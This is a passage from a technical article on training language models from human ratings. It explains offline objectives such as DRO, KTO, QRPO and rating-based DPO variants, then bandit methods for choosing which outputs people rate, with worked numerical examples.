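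Another remedy is to subtract the average rating, so that training makes below-average outputs less likely. In REINFORCE, such a baseline affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, because the subtracted term averages to zero over outputs sampled from the current policy. The logged outputs do not come from the current policy, so here the baseline changes what the model learns.

A "doubly robust" objective combines logged ratings with a reward model's predictions r̂. For a logged output y, it is

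(r(y) − r̂(y)) π(y) + Σ r̂(y′) π(y′)

where the sum covers other possible outputs as well. Suppose the reward model predicts 2.5, 3.5 and 4 for A, B and C, and the log contains only A, with its rating of 2. The objective becomes 2π(A) + 3.5π(B) + 4π(C). The logged rating has corrected the prediction for A, and the predictions for B and C are good enough to favour C. Kreutzer and colleagues report that this objective was the most successful in one set of machine translation experiments. It still depends on the reward model for every output that users never saw.

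### The unknown constant

The KL-penalised solution offers a way to use stored ratings without importance weights. With the prompt x written out, the earlier formula for the reward of output y is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where π is now the best policy. This holds for every output, whichever model or person wrote it. A developer can therefore treat fine-tuning as regression and adjust the policy until the right-hand side matches the rating of each output in the dataset.

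The obstacle is Z(x). In the running example with β = 1, the break-even rating for the prompt is β log Z(x) = 3.67. Training should make outputs rated above this more probable and outputs rated below it less probable. B's rating of 3 is below it, so B's probability should drop from 0.30 to 0.15. If A and C had each been rated 1, the break-even rating would be 2.07, and the same rating of 3 should raise B's probability to 0.76. A developer who has a rating only for B therefore has one equation with two unknowns, Z(x) and B's new probability.

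Estimating Z by sampling is rarely practical. Z equals the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's outputs, and at a typical β of 0.1, the best outputs dominate that average. A five-star output counts about 22,000 times as much as a four-star one. If one output in a thousand deserves five stars and the rest four, the rare output contributes 22 times as much to Z as all the others together, but a sample of 20 would almost certainly miss it. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 takes about 10^40 samples.

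### Learning the constant alongside the policy

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, replace β log Z(x) with a second network, V(x), that predicts it from the prompt. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), trains both networks to minimise

½ (r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)))²

The policy learns to make an output more probable if its rating exceeds V(x), while a second term pulls the policy back towards the reference model. V(x) learns to match the average of the rating minus the log-ratio term.

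Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a single best solution if the dataset's outputs cover everything the reference model can produce. The loss is zero only when the policy equals π₀ e^((r−V)/β), and since the policy's probabilities must sum to one, V must equal β log Z.

Real datasets are far from that condition. If each prompt has only one rated output, the loss has another, useless minimum, in which V(x) equals the rating for every prompt and the policy stays identical to the reference model. The method therefore relies on V generalising across prompts, predicting the typical rating for a prompt instead of memorising the one in the data.

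The researchers tested DRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses rated by GPT-4. They fine-tuned models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters and used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge the responses. DRO's responses beat those of KTO, a method that trains on good/bad labels, in 63% of comparisons for the smaller model and 58% for the larger. But DRO had more detailed information, because KTO received only labels showing whether each rating was above the average of its batch.

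In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons. Using the same value of V for all prompts lowered this to 72.1%, so learning a separate value for each prompt helped moderately. Using one network as both policy and V lowered it much further, to 55.5%. These experiments allowed the same prompt to appear with several responses, which makes V easier to learn than from a log with one rating per prompt.

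### Good and bad labels

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do not try to recover Z. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, needs only a label of good or bad for each output. It borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Let u be log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the change in an output's log-probability since the start of fine-tuning. With equal weight on both labels, the loss is

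good output: 1 − σ(β(u − z))

bad output: 1 − σ(β(z − u))

where σ is the logistic function and z is the reference point. Training raises u above z for good outputs and lowers it below z for bad ones.

In theory, z is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average of u over the policy's own outputs. Sampling those outputs would be slow, so the developers use one estimate of z for each batch. They pair each prompt in the batch with the output to a different prompt, average the resulting values of u, and replace a negative average with zero.

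This reference point doesn't account for how hard a prompt is. A thumbs down on a prompt that the model nearly always gets wrong lowers the output's probability just as it would on an easy prompt, even though a bad output is expected on the hard one. In DRO, a low V(x) for the hard prompt would make the reduction smaller.

The logistic function also limits the influence of extreme examples. An output's effect on training is greatest when u equals z, and about 14 times smaller when β(u − z) reaches 4 or −4. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this protects the model from mislabelled examples, but acknowledge it can also make the model ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

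To use KTO with star ratings, a developer has to choose a threshold between good and bad. If 4 and above counts as good, then a 4 is treated the same as a 5, and a 1 the same as a 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving extreme ratings more weight, which recovers some of the lost detail.

KTO was tested on Mistral-7B with the OpenAssistant dataset, using GPT-4 to compare the model's responses with reference ones. KTO won 65.2% of comparisons when trained on all the data and 63.1% when trained on only one output per prompt, against 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error for the last two results overlap, but KTO used 72% less data for its result. In a separate experiment, removing the reference point z lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

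The labels in these experiments came from comparisons, with the preferred output labelled good and the other bad. The experiments show that KTO can learn from unpaired labels, but not how well it works when users have different standards for giving a thumbs up. Matrenok and colleagues also cite an independent study in which KTO did worse than DPO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* builds on the same loss to train language models that generate text by removing noise.

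### Ratings as quantiles

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that Z becomes known. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces each output's reward with the fraction of the reference model's outputs to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards vary continuously, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for an output from the reference model. Z then follows from a simple integral and is the same for every prompt:

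Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, the break-even point is a quantile of 0.77, so training should raise the probability only of outputs that are better than about 77% of the reference model's outputs. With β = 0.01, the break-even point rises to 0.95.

To estimate the quantiles, QRPO's developers generate between 1 and 20 reference outputs per prompt and score them all. A log with one human rating per prompt is therefore not enough unless a reward model can score the additional outputs. QRPO is mainly a way to use a reward model without generating new outputs throughout training.

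Coarse ratings cause another difficulty because their ties and jumps make the quantiles non-uniform. In the running example, A, B and C have quantiles of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With β = 1, the true Z is 2.04, while the formula gives 1.72. For rewards with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues derive a version that estimates Z directly from the quantiles. Quantiles also discard the distances between ratings, so C would have the same quantile whether it was rated one point above B or three.

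The researchers trained 225 models with each of four methods and scored the chat data with a reward model called ArmoRM. On UltraFeedback, the best QRPO version of Llama 8B won 49.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons after a correction for length, against 39.4% for DPO and 47.0% for SimPO, a variant of DPO. With Mistral 7B, all three scored 38.8%. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a solution passed, QRPO reached 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. QRPO can clearly learn from consistent machine scores, but these experiments provide little evidence of how well it works with human ratings.

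### Subtracting two rated outputs

If a prompt has two rated outputs, subtracting one equation from the other removes Z:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]

A developer can fit the policy to the difference in ratings between two outputs to the same prompt by minimizing squared error. Richemond and colleagues show that this method is closely related to DRO. If V is optimal for the current policy at every step, DRO's loss becomes a variance over the outputs to each prompt. Estimating that variance requires at least two outputs per prompt, and with exactly two, the estimate reduces to the squared error in the rating difference.

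The equation fixes only the ratio between the two outputs' new probabilities, so a policy can satisfy it by making both less probable and shifting the difference to outputs that nobody has rated. Two excellent responses rated 5 and 4 give the same equation as two poor ones rated 2 and 1, although a developer would want to keep the first pair and discard the second. If every possible output were rated, the equations would together determine the best policy, but with only two rated outputs per prompt, ignoring the absolute level of the ratings can matter.

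Training on how much better one output is than another does not guarantee better results than training only on which is better. Matrenok and colleagues tested REBEL, a method that uses the size of the difference. It solved 26.1% of the programming problems, compared with 30.2% for DPO, which uses only the preference. On UltraFeedback, the two methods were practically equal for Llama 8B.

### DPO with rating information

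Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine the two kinds of data. Their dataset records both which of two outputs is better and the rating gap g, the better output's rating minus the other's. Let Δ be the difference in log-ratios inside the square brackets above, with y₁ as the better output. The methods then differ only in their loss for each pair:

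| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) |
| Rating gap only (Distilled DPO) | (g − βΔ)² |
| RDPO | −log σ(βΔ − (β/β₁)g) |
| RIPO | (βΔ − (β/β₁)g − ½)² |
| ML-RDPO | −log σ(βΔ) + (g − βΔ)² / (2s²) |

RDPO comes from adding the rating to the unknown reward in the KL-penalised objective. When the rating gap is larger, the policy has to separate the two outputs further to reach the same loss. A smaller β₁ gives the ratings more influence. RIPO applies the same idea to a squared loss, so it does not need the Bradley-Terry model.

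ML-RDPO treats the comparison and the rating gap as two separate measurements of the true reward difference. It assumes the rating gap is normally distributed around the true difference with variance s², and its error is independent of the comparison. A smaller s² gives the ratings more influence. Because the loss is the sum of a comparison term and a rating term, a developer can leave out the rating term for pairs without ratings. RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair.

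A normal distribution can only approximate the gaps between star ratings, which are whole numbers from −4 to 4 on a five-point scale. Independence fails outright if the developer uses the ratings to decide which output is better.

#### How much ratings could speed up learning

Viano and colleagues measure the quality of the ratings by Err, the average squared difference between the gap in two outputs' true rewards and the gap in their ratings. Err stays the same if a rater scores both outputs one point lower, because the rating gap doesn't change, but it increases if a rater uses only the middle of the scale and the gaps become too small.

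The researchers then prove upper limits on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are

DPO: √(C R² e^(4R) / N)

RDPO: √(C × min(R² e^(4R) / N, Err))

ML-RDPO: √(C × min(R² e^R, R² + s²) / N)

where N is the number of pairs, R is the largest possible reward, and C grows if the dataset rarely contains outputs that the trained policy might favour. For RDPO, the result measures the shortfall under a somewhat weaker KL penalty.

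The exponential terms arise because large reward differences are hard to estimate from comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the better output 98.2% of the time if the rewards differ by 4 and 99.97% of the time if they differ by 8, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two cases apart. A rating gap measures the difference directly. With R = 4 and s² = 1, the two terms in ML-RDPO's minimum are about 874 and 17, so reaching the same limit from the comparison term alone would take about 51 times as many pairs. These are worst-case limits, so the actual saving could be much smaller.

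RDPO's limit also shows that imperfect ratings stop helping once the dataset has enough pairs, because Err does not shrink as the dataset grows and the comparisons eventually become more informative than the ratings. In theory, β₁ should depend on Err, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true rewards. The researchers instead tried five values on one model and used the best one for two others of similar size.

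#### Experiments with accurate and corrupted ratings

Viano and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B on UltraFeedback and tested each on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing the models' responses with GPT-4's. RDPO was the best method in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. ML-RDPO was best in two, and RPO, an earlier method, was best in one. All three methods use both comparisons and rating gaps, and no method that used only one of them came first in any test.

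One robustness test swapped the ratings of the better and worse outputs in 10% or 30% of pairs. RDPO deteriorated quickly with a β₁ of 1/40, which makes it rely heavily on the ratings, but was almost unaffected with a β₁ of 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings led to a similar conclusion. In another experiment, ML-RDPO still beat DPO with Mistral 7B when only half of the pairs had ratings.

These results are a good reason to keep rating gaps when a developer already has them. But the original ratings came from GPT-4, and the researchers corrupted them at random. Human raters tend to repeat their errors. A person who consistently overrates long answers, for example, would skew every affected pair in the same direction. The losses also use only the gap between two ratings, and Viano and colleagues leave open how to make full use of the individual scores.

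## Choosing which output to have rated next

A developer who collects ratings during training, instead of using a stored set, can choose which outputs people rate. Choosing well matters because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give the example of medical assistance, where each judgement may need an expert's careful attention.

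The output that currently looks best is likely to please the user, but its rating may reveal little new. An output with an uncertain rating could turn out to be better, or it could be poor. Bandit researchers call choosing the first exploitation and choosing the second exploration. They evaluate a learner's choices by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. If the best output would earn 4 each time and the learner shows outputs worth 3, 4 and 2, its regret is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

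Regret is a natural measure when the raters are also the product's users, because they have to put up with every poor output. A developer who pays annotators cares mainly about the quality of the final model, so they can explore more.

### The linear bandit

To predict the rating of an output that nobody has rated, a learner has to assume that it shares something with the rated ones. The linear bandit describes each output by a list of numbers, its feature vector a, and assumes that the rating is

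R = ⟨a, θ⟩ + noise

Here θ contains one rater's weights, and ⟨a, θ⟩ is the weighted sum a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … over all the features. The learner knows the features but not the weights. Each rating has its own noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and fixed variance.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) call linear reward a standard assumption in research on human feedback (*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*). They note that, for language models, the features can come from a pre-trained model with its final layer removed. The example below uses two simpler features: the number of examples in an answer and whether the answer is concise (1 for yes, 0 for no).

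The formula makes strong assumptions about the rater:

- The weights are fixed. The rater values concision as much in the hundredth answer as in the first, and one answer does not influence the rating of the next.
- The noise is equally large everywhere. The rater is as consistent about a superb answer as about a mediocre one.
- The scale has no ceiling. Every additional example raises the expected rating by the same amount, even if the answer already deserves full marks.

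### Learning from two ratings

Suppose a person rates answers from 0 to 10, and the learner subtracts 5 so that a middling answer scores zero. Before receiving any ratings, the learner treats each weight as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is the prior, written N(0, I). The noise also has variance 1.

The person gives 7 to a long answer with one example, which has features (1, 0), and 8 to a concise answer with one example, which has features (1, 1). The centred ratings are 2 and 3. The most probable weights minimise

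½(2 − θ₁)² + ½(3 − θ₁ − θ₂)² + ½(θ₁² + θ₂²)

The first two terms penalise weights that fit the ratings badly, and the last penalises weights far from the prior's mean. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

3θ₁ + θ₂ = 5

θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 3

The solution is θ = (1.4, 0.8). Because the prior and the noise are both normal, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is also normal, and its mean is this solution. Inverting the coefficient matrix on the left-hand side gives the remaining uncertainty in the two weights, which have variances of 0.4 and 0.6 and a covariance of −0.2.

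| Answer | Features | Centred rating | Predicted rating | Variance of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, one example | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Concise, one example | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Concise, no example | (0, 1) | none | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The learner can now predict a rating for a kind of answer the person has never rated. The first two predictions are below the actual ratings because the prior pulls the weights towards zero. The covariance is negative because the rating of 3 mainly constrains the sum of the weights, so if examples matter more, concision must matter less.

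Predicted ratings have no ceiling here either, so a concise answer with four examples gets a centred rating of 6.4, which is 11.4 on the original scale, above the maximum of 10.

The ratings appear only on the right-hand side of the equations, so they do not affect the variances. Ratings of −4 and 1 would have left the same uncertainty. A learner can therefore calculate how informative a rating will be before anyone gives it. This depends on assuming that all ratings are equally noisy.

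### One step of posterior sampling

For the next prompt, the model produces a long answer with one example, predicted to score 1.4, and a concise answer without one, predicted to score 0.8. A learner that always shows the answer with the higher prediction would choose the long one. If further ratings kept confirming the 1.4, the learner would never try the concise answer, so its prediction would stay at 0.8 and the variance of that prediction would never fall below 0.5. If the concise answer's true value were 2, the learner would lose 0.6 points on every such prompt.

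Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, avoids this problem by choosing the action that is best under one random draw from current beliefs. If the learner draws the weights (0.9, 1.3) from the posterior, the long answer is worth 0.9 and the concise one 1.3, so the learner shows the concise one. The concise answer has the higher value in about 31% of draws.

If the person rates the concise answer 8 out of 10, a centred rating of 3, the second equation becomes θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 6. The posterior mean moves to (1.125, 1.625), and the concise answer's variance drops from 0.6 to 0.375. The concise answer will now win about 69% of draws. With a rating of 5 out of 10, it would win only 16%. The learner thus tries an option often while it might be the best, but rarely once the evidence is against it, and the developer doesn't need to set an exploration rate.

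*No One Size Fits All* (2026) applies the same kind of update to a different task. To reduce hallucinations, it uses Thompson sampling with Bayesian linear regression to choose how to rewrite a user's query before a language model answers it.

A simpler version handles thumbs up and thumbs down. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) uses it to choose how a robot speaks to people in a public place, with on-site user ratings as one of the rewards. The learner counts the good and bad ratings for each option and models the option's success rate with a beta distribution. Starting from counts of 1 and 1, three good ratings and one bad one give counts of 4 and 2 and an average estimated success rate of 67%. At each step, the learner draws a success rate for every option from its distribution and uses the option with the highest draw. This version has no features, so a rating of one option doesn't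 affect the estimates for the others.

To allow for a rater whose judgments change over time, the robot's algorithm can also shrink the old counts before adding each new rating. With a factor of 0.9, a rating keeps 35% of its weight after ten more ratings. The main results use a factor of 1, which keeps old ratings at full weight.

### Starting from earlier comparisons

Many developers already have a large archive of pairwise comparisons when they begin collecting ratings. Agnihotri and colleagues designed warmPref-PS (preference-warmed posterior sampling) to use both. The algorithm uses the archived comparisons to turn a vague prior into an informed one, then updates it with new ratings as in the example above. Its intended uses include personalisation, where the comparisons come from the general population and the ratings from a single user, and training in which a reward model supplies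 the new ratings.

The person who made the comparisons may not share the rater's tastes, so the algorithm gives that person separate weights, ϑ, and describes their competence with two parameters.

*Knowledgeability*, λ, controls how close ϑ is to the rater's θ. Each weight in ϑ equals the corresponding weight in θ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1/λ. In personalisation, λ measures how closely the user resembles the general population.

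*Deliberateness*, β, controls how reliably the person chooses the output that is better according to ϑ. This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the difference in rewards multiplied by β. When β = 0, both outputs are equally likely to be chosen. When β is large, the person is likely to choose the output with the higher reward even if the difference is small. Someone can be deliberate but misinformed, with a high β and a low λ, or well informed but careless.

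#### The three-part loss

The most probable values of θ and ϑ minimise the sum of three losses. With σ as the logistic function and the noise variance set to 1, they are

L₁ = ½ Σ (R − ⟨a, θ⟩)², summed over the ratings

L₂ = −Σ log σ(β⟨a⁺ − a⁻, ϑ⟩), summed over the comparisons, with a⁺ as the preferred output

L₃ = (λ²/2) ‖θ − ϑ‖² + ½ (θ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (θ − μ₀)

L₁ fits the ratings and L₂ fits the comparisons. The first half of L₃ ties the two sets of weights together, and the second half keeps θ near the original prior, which has mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The example with two ratings used only L₁ and the second half of L₃.

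Suppose the archive contains one comparison, in which someone with β = 1 preferred the concise answer without an example to the long one with an example. If λ is very large, this comparison moves the most probable weights after the same two ratings from (1.4, 0.8) to (1.11, 1.19), which makes the unrated answer the slight favourite. If λ = 1, the weights move only to (1.19, 1.08), and the long answer stays ahead.

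Posterior sampling also needs random draws from the posterior, which is no longer normal because of the logistic term in L₂. The practical version of the algorithm approximates a draw by adding normal noise to every rating, keeping or dropping each comparison on a coin toss, and shifting the priors at random, then minimising the loss again.

When the only data are ratings, this procedure produces exact draws from the posterior. For example, noise might change the ratings of 2 and 3 to 1.2 and 3.1, and move the prior's mean from (0, 0) to (−0.3, 0.4). The equations become 3θ₁ + θ₂ = 4 and θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 3.5. Their solution is (0.9, 1.3), the draw used earlier.

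*Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) also combines absolute and relative feedback, but its comparisons depend on each option's probability of beating another rather than directly on the rewards. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach behind warmPref-PS to sequences of decisions, where people compare whole courses of action.

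### The regret bound

Agnihotri and colleagues prove an upper limit on warmPref-PS's expected regret. Let K be the number of possible outputs, N the number of archived comparisons, and T the horizon, meaning the number of ratings the learner will collect. The proof uses a shortlist of every output that won at least one comparison and every output that never appeared in one. The limit is

√(T f₂ (ln f₂ + f₁ ln(K/f₁))) + 2√(2 ln K) × T × (f̃₁ + 1/T)

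where f₁ limits the probability that the best output is missing from the shortlist, f₂ limits the shortlist's expected length, and f̃₁ is f₁ − 1/T.

With more comparisons f̃₁ approaches zero, so the second term approaches the constant 2√(2 ln K). Agnihotri and colleagues emphasise this case. But for a fixed number of comparisons, the second term keeps growing with the horizon, because f̃₁ contains a part that does not depend on T:

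(1 − μ_min)^(2N)

Here μ_min is the probability of drawing the least likely output for a comparison. With ten equally likely outputs and 20 comparisons, this part is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. The second term is then about 11 for 100 ratings, 68 for 1,000 and 639 for 10,000. Without any comparisons, the same theory gives a limit of √(TK ln K), which is 480 for 10,000 ratings. Over a long horizon, using the archived comparisons therefore gives a weaker guarantee than ignoring them.

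This is a weakness of the proof more than of the algorithm. The proof allows for a large loss at every step whenever the best output is missing from the shortlist, even though new ratings would help the learner find it. The growth is also easy to prevent in a small problem, where 44 comparisons are enough to keep this part of f̃₁ below 1/T for 10,000 ratings. But a language model has more than 10^100 possible texts, so the smallest probability is practically zero and no realistic number of comparisons makes the bound informative.

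### Experiments with simulated raters

Agnihotri and colleagues tested the practical version on synthetic data because they knew of no suitable public dataset. Their standard setting had 10 outputs, 4 features, 20 comparisons and a horizon of 100 ratings, and they averaged the results over 5 runs. Regret fell by 25 to 50% with only five comparisons from a simulated person of mediocre deliberateness (β = 5).

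The benefit persisted in harder problems. With five features and strongly correlated outputs, the algorithm had a total regret of 34.8, while posterior sampling without the comparisons had 64.2. The algorithm also beat the alternatives when it assumed the wrong β or λ, when it had to estimate β from the data, and when the simulated person always chose the output that ϑ favoured instead of choosing at random according to the formula.

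These tests show that even a few comparisons can help if the model of the rater is roughly right, but not how much they would help with real raters. The simulated ratings always followed the linear formula with independent normal noise, and the robustness tests changed only the source of the comparisons. No test included a rater who becomes stricter, avoids the ends of the scale or gives whole-number scores.

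The standard simulation also made the comparisons unusually relevant. With λ = 100, the typical error in each of the other person's weights is only 0.01, so the two people have almost identical tastes. Two real people would probably differ far more, and a new user could differ from the general population in a consistent direction. Regret fell as λ rose in the experiments, but λ describes only random differences in taste.

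Real people's reliability can also depend on the subject. Liu and colleagues replace the fixed β with a function of information about the person and allow it to be negative. A negative value describes someone who tends to prefer the worse answer, perhaps because a confident mistake sounds convincing. warmPref-PS assumes that β is at least zero, so it treats such choices as evidence for the worse answer, and collecting more of them makes the prior worse.

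### Learning one user's weights

The linear bandit is most plausible for language models when the aim is to learn one person's taste from a few well-chosen features. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn such features from comparisons by many people who judged the same responses. Each feature is a base reward function that scores a quality such as formality or conciseness. A user's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, so adapting to a new user requires learning only a few weights. On one dataset, using more than six features brought little improvement.

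The system, PReF, asks the new user to compare pairs of responses and picks each pair to reduce the uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. It finds the combination of features whose weight is least certain, then generates two responses that differ in that combination. After the two ratings in the earlier example, it would pair a more concise answer containing fewer examples with a longer one containing more.

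PReF predicted users' preferences as well with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones, though this test relied heavily on language models simulating users. Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 comparisons to train the system and 15 more to evaluate it. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's in 67% of cases (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is good evidence that a few weights can capture something useful about a real person, but the volunteer study did not compare chosen questions with random ones.

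*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing methods of this kind for representing each user by a single estimate of the weights. PReF uses uncertainty to choose its questions, but then treats the final estimate as exact when it personalises its responses.

Uncertainty should affect the choice differently when the aim is to serve a user rather than to learn. Suppose one answer has a predicted rating of 4.2, give or take 1, and another has 4.0, give or take 0.2. A learner gains more from having the first one rated. For the final choice, Liu and colleagues recommend cautiously picking the answer with the highest lower confidence limit. Here the limits are 3.2 and 3.8, so the user would get the second answer.

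### Which pairs are worth asking about

Most recent work on choosing questions for language models also uses comparisons, and the best outputs to compare are not necessarily the best to rate. How much a rating reduces uncertainty under the linear bandit depends only on the output's features, whereas a comparison under the Bradley-Terry model is most informative when the two rewards are close. With the same features, comparing outputs whose rewards differ by 4 adds only about a fourteenth as much information as comparing equals, because the answer is almost certain in advance.

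Zhao and Jun build on this by arguing for choosing pairs where the better response is still unclear, rather than the pair with the most uncertain reward difference. If the estimated difference is 5, give or take 3, the better response is already clear. If it is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the uncertainty is smaller but either response could be better, so they would ask about this pair. Their methods outperformed existing ones on synthetic data and real preference datasets. Agnihotri and colleagues use a related rule in an extension of warmPref-PS, which requests a new comparison only if the two best outputs have similar predicted rewards.

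Zhao and Jun aim to identify the better response in every pair. When the reward is used for fine-tuning with a KL penalty, the size of the reward difference also matters, because it determines how far the policy's probabilities should shift. A developer may therefore want to collect more ratings to estimate a large difference more precisely, even when it is already clear which response is better.

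*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by disagreement within a reward model. The researchers added 100 small networks to a shared language model, each giving its own estimate of the reward. For every prompt, their nine-billion-parameter Gemma model generated 16 responses, and they collected a preference for the pair on which the networks' predicted choice probabilities varied most. If all the networks predict a 50% chance that the first response will be preferred, the pair is a known tie and not worth rating. If their predictions range from 10% to 90%, a rating will show which networks are wrong.

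One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of outputs was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A random choice could easily have used up a judgement on the first pair.

Asghari and colleagues' system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Some of this gain came from updating the policy and reward model during collection, which improved results even when the pairs were random. They project a 1,000-fold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced human judges in both training and evaluation, so the experiment did not test what happens when judges tire or change their standards.

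Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Zhao and Jun about which pairs to choose. They collected responses from 30 language models and favoured pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. One of their methods, adapted from posterior sampling, draws twice from the posterior distribution over rewards and pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under the other. The resulting datasets matched or beat those from standard methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. A language model provided the annotations.

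The disagreement probably reflects different goals. A close pair helps a reward model learn exactly where one response becomes better than another, while a policy trained directly on pairs may learn more from a clear contrast between good and bad. Neither rule minimises regret, since both by design select responses that may be far from the best.

Choosing pairs does not always work better than picking them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models of up to seven billion parameters with an online form of DPO. Its selection method picked the prompts for which the policy's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in the rewards implied by the policy. AI judges did not consistently prefer the models trained this way more often than those trained on random pairs.

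Selection did make training more stable for the weakest model, Gemma-2B. In harmlessness training with one of the judges, random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with results varying greatly between runs, while selected pairs left the score almost unchanged.

This result is consistent with the one from Asghari and colleagues, because the two methods measure different things. A policy may have many ways to phrase an answer even when the reward model predicts with certainty that they are all equally good. Unpredictable wording is therefore a poor guide to which judgements would be informative, and disagreement between reward estimates is a more direct one.

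The selection method also took about 20 times as long per round as random choice. That is hard to justify when an AI judge can label more pairs almost immediately. When each rating takes a specialist several minutes, the extra computing time may cost less than the ratings it saves, provided the method does save some.

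## When the reward is not linear in the features

A linear reward lets a learner predict the ratings of all outputs from the ratings of a few. With 10 features and no noise, the ratings of 10 suitably different outputs determine the 10 weights, which then predict the rating of every other output. Noise increases the number of ratings needed, but it still depends mainly on the features. The usual upper bound on regret after n ratings grows as √(dn log k), where d is the number of features and k the number of possible outputs. Going from a thousand possible outputs to 10^100 raises this bound less than sixfold.

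These savings disappear if no weighted sum of the features matches what the rater wants.

### Two qualities that matter only together

Suppose a person rates four versions of a letter. The greeting and the body can each be casual or formal. The rater mainly wants the tone to be consistent.

| Greeting and body | Rating | Best linear prediction | Share if trained on ratings | Share if trained on predictions |
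|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, casual | 4 | 2.75 | 25% | 14% |
| Formal, casual | 2 | 3.25 | 3% | 24% |
| Casual, formal | 2 | 3.25 | 3% | 24% |
| Formal, formal | 5 | 3.75 | 68% | 39% |

No weighted sum can rank these letters correctly. Let c be the score of the all-casual letter, and let a formal greeting add g and a formal body add b. The two consistent letters score c and c + g + b, and the two mixed letters score c + g and c + b. Both pairs total 2c + g + b, so the consistent letters cannot both score higher than the mixed ones.

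The best linear fit adds half a point for each formal part and misses every rating by 1.25 points. More ratings of the same four letters would not improve it. The last two columns show the best policy with a KL penalty of β = 1, starting from a reference model that produces each letter a quarter of the time. A policy trained on the linear predictions produces a mixed letter 47% of the time, compared with 7% for one trained on the actual ratings.

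A third feature, equal to 1 only when both parts are formal, solves the problem. The rating is then exactly 4 − 2 × (formal greeting) − 2 × (formal body) + 5 × (both formal). But the developer has to know which combination to add. With 768 features there are 294,528 possible pairs, and including them all would eliminate most of the savings from linearity.

### The last hidden layer as features

Neural networks learn useful combinations of this kind in their hidden layers. People who assume linearity therefore usually justify it by taking the features from a large network's last hidden layer and putting a linear layer on top, as in HelpSteer2's reward model. The predictions are then linear in those features by construction.

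People's ratings may not be linear in the network's features, and the theory needs both linearity and fixed features. If the developer trains the whole network on ratings, the features change and the guarantees no longer apply. Freezing the network keeps the features fixed, but they then contain only what the network learned in earlier training, which may leave out something that raters care about.

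The reward model's original training data may also differ from what the fine-tuned model produces. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict absolute scores for images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. On similar images, it gave the preferred image the higher score in 65.4% of pairs, which is about as accurate as a single human judge. On images from newer generators, it gave most of them the maximum score and ordered them almost at random.

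This model's reward was not linear in frozen features, so a more flexible reward model does not prevent the problem. The researchers attribute the problem to the scores themselves, which depend on the general quality of the images in the dataset. A picture that deserved full marks among early Stable Diffusion images may be ordinary today. A version trained on pairwise comparisons chose correctly in about 72% of clear-cut pairs of modern images, but it was trained on a different dataset, so its result does not isolate the effect of using ratings.

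### How a small error grows

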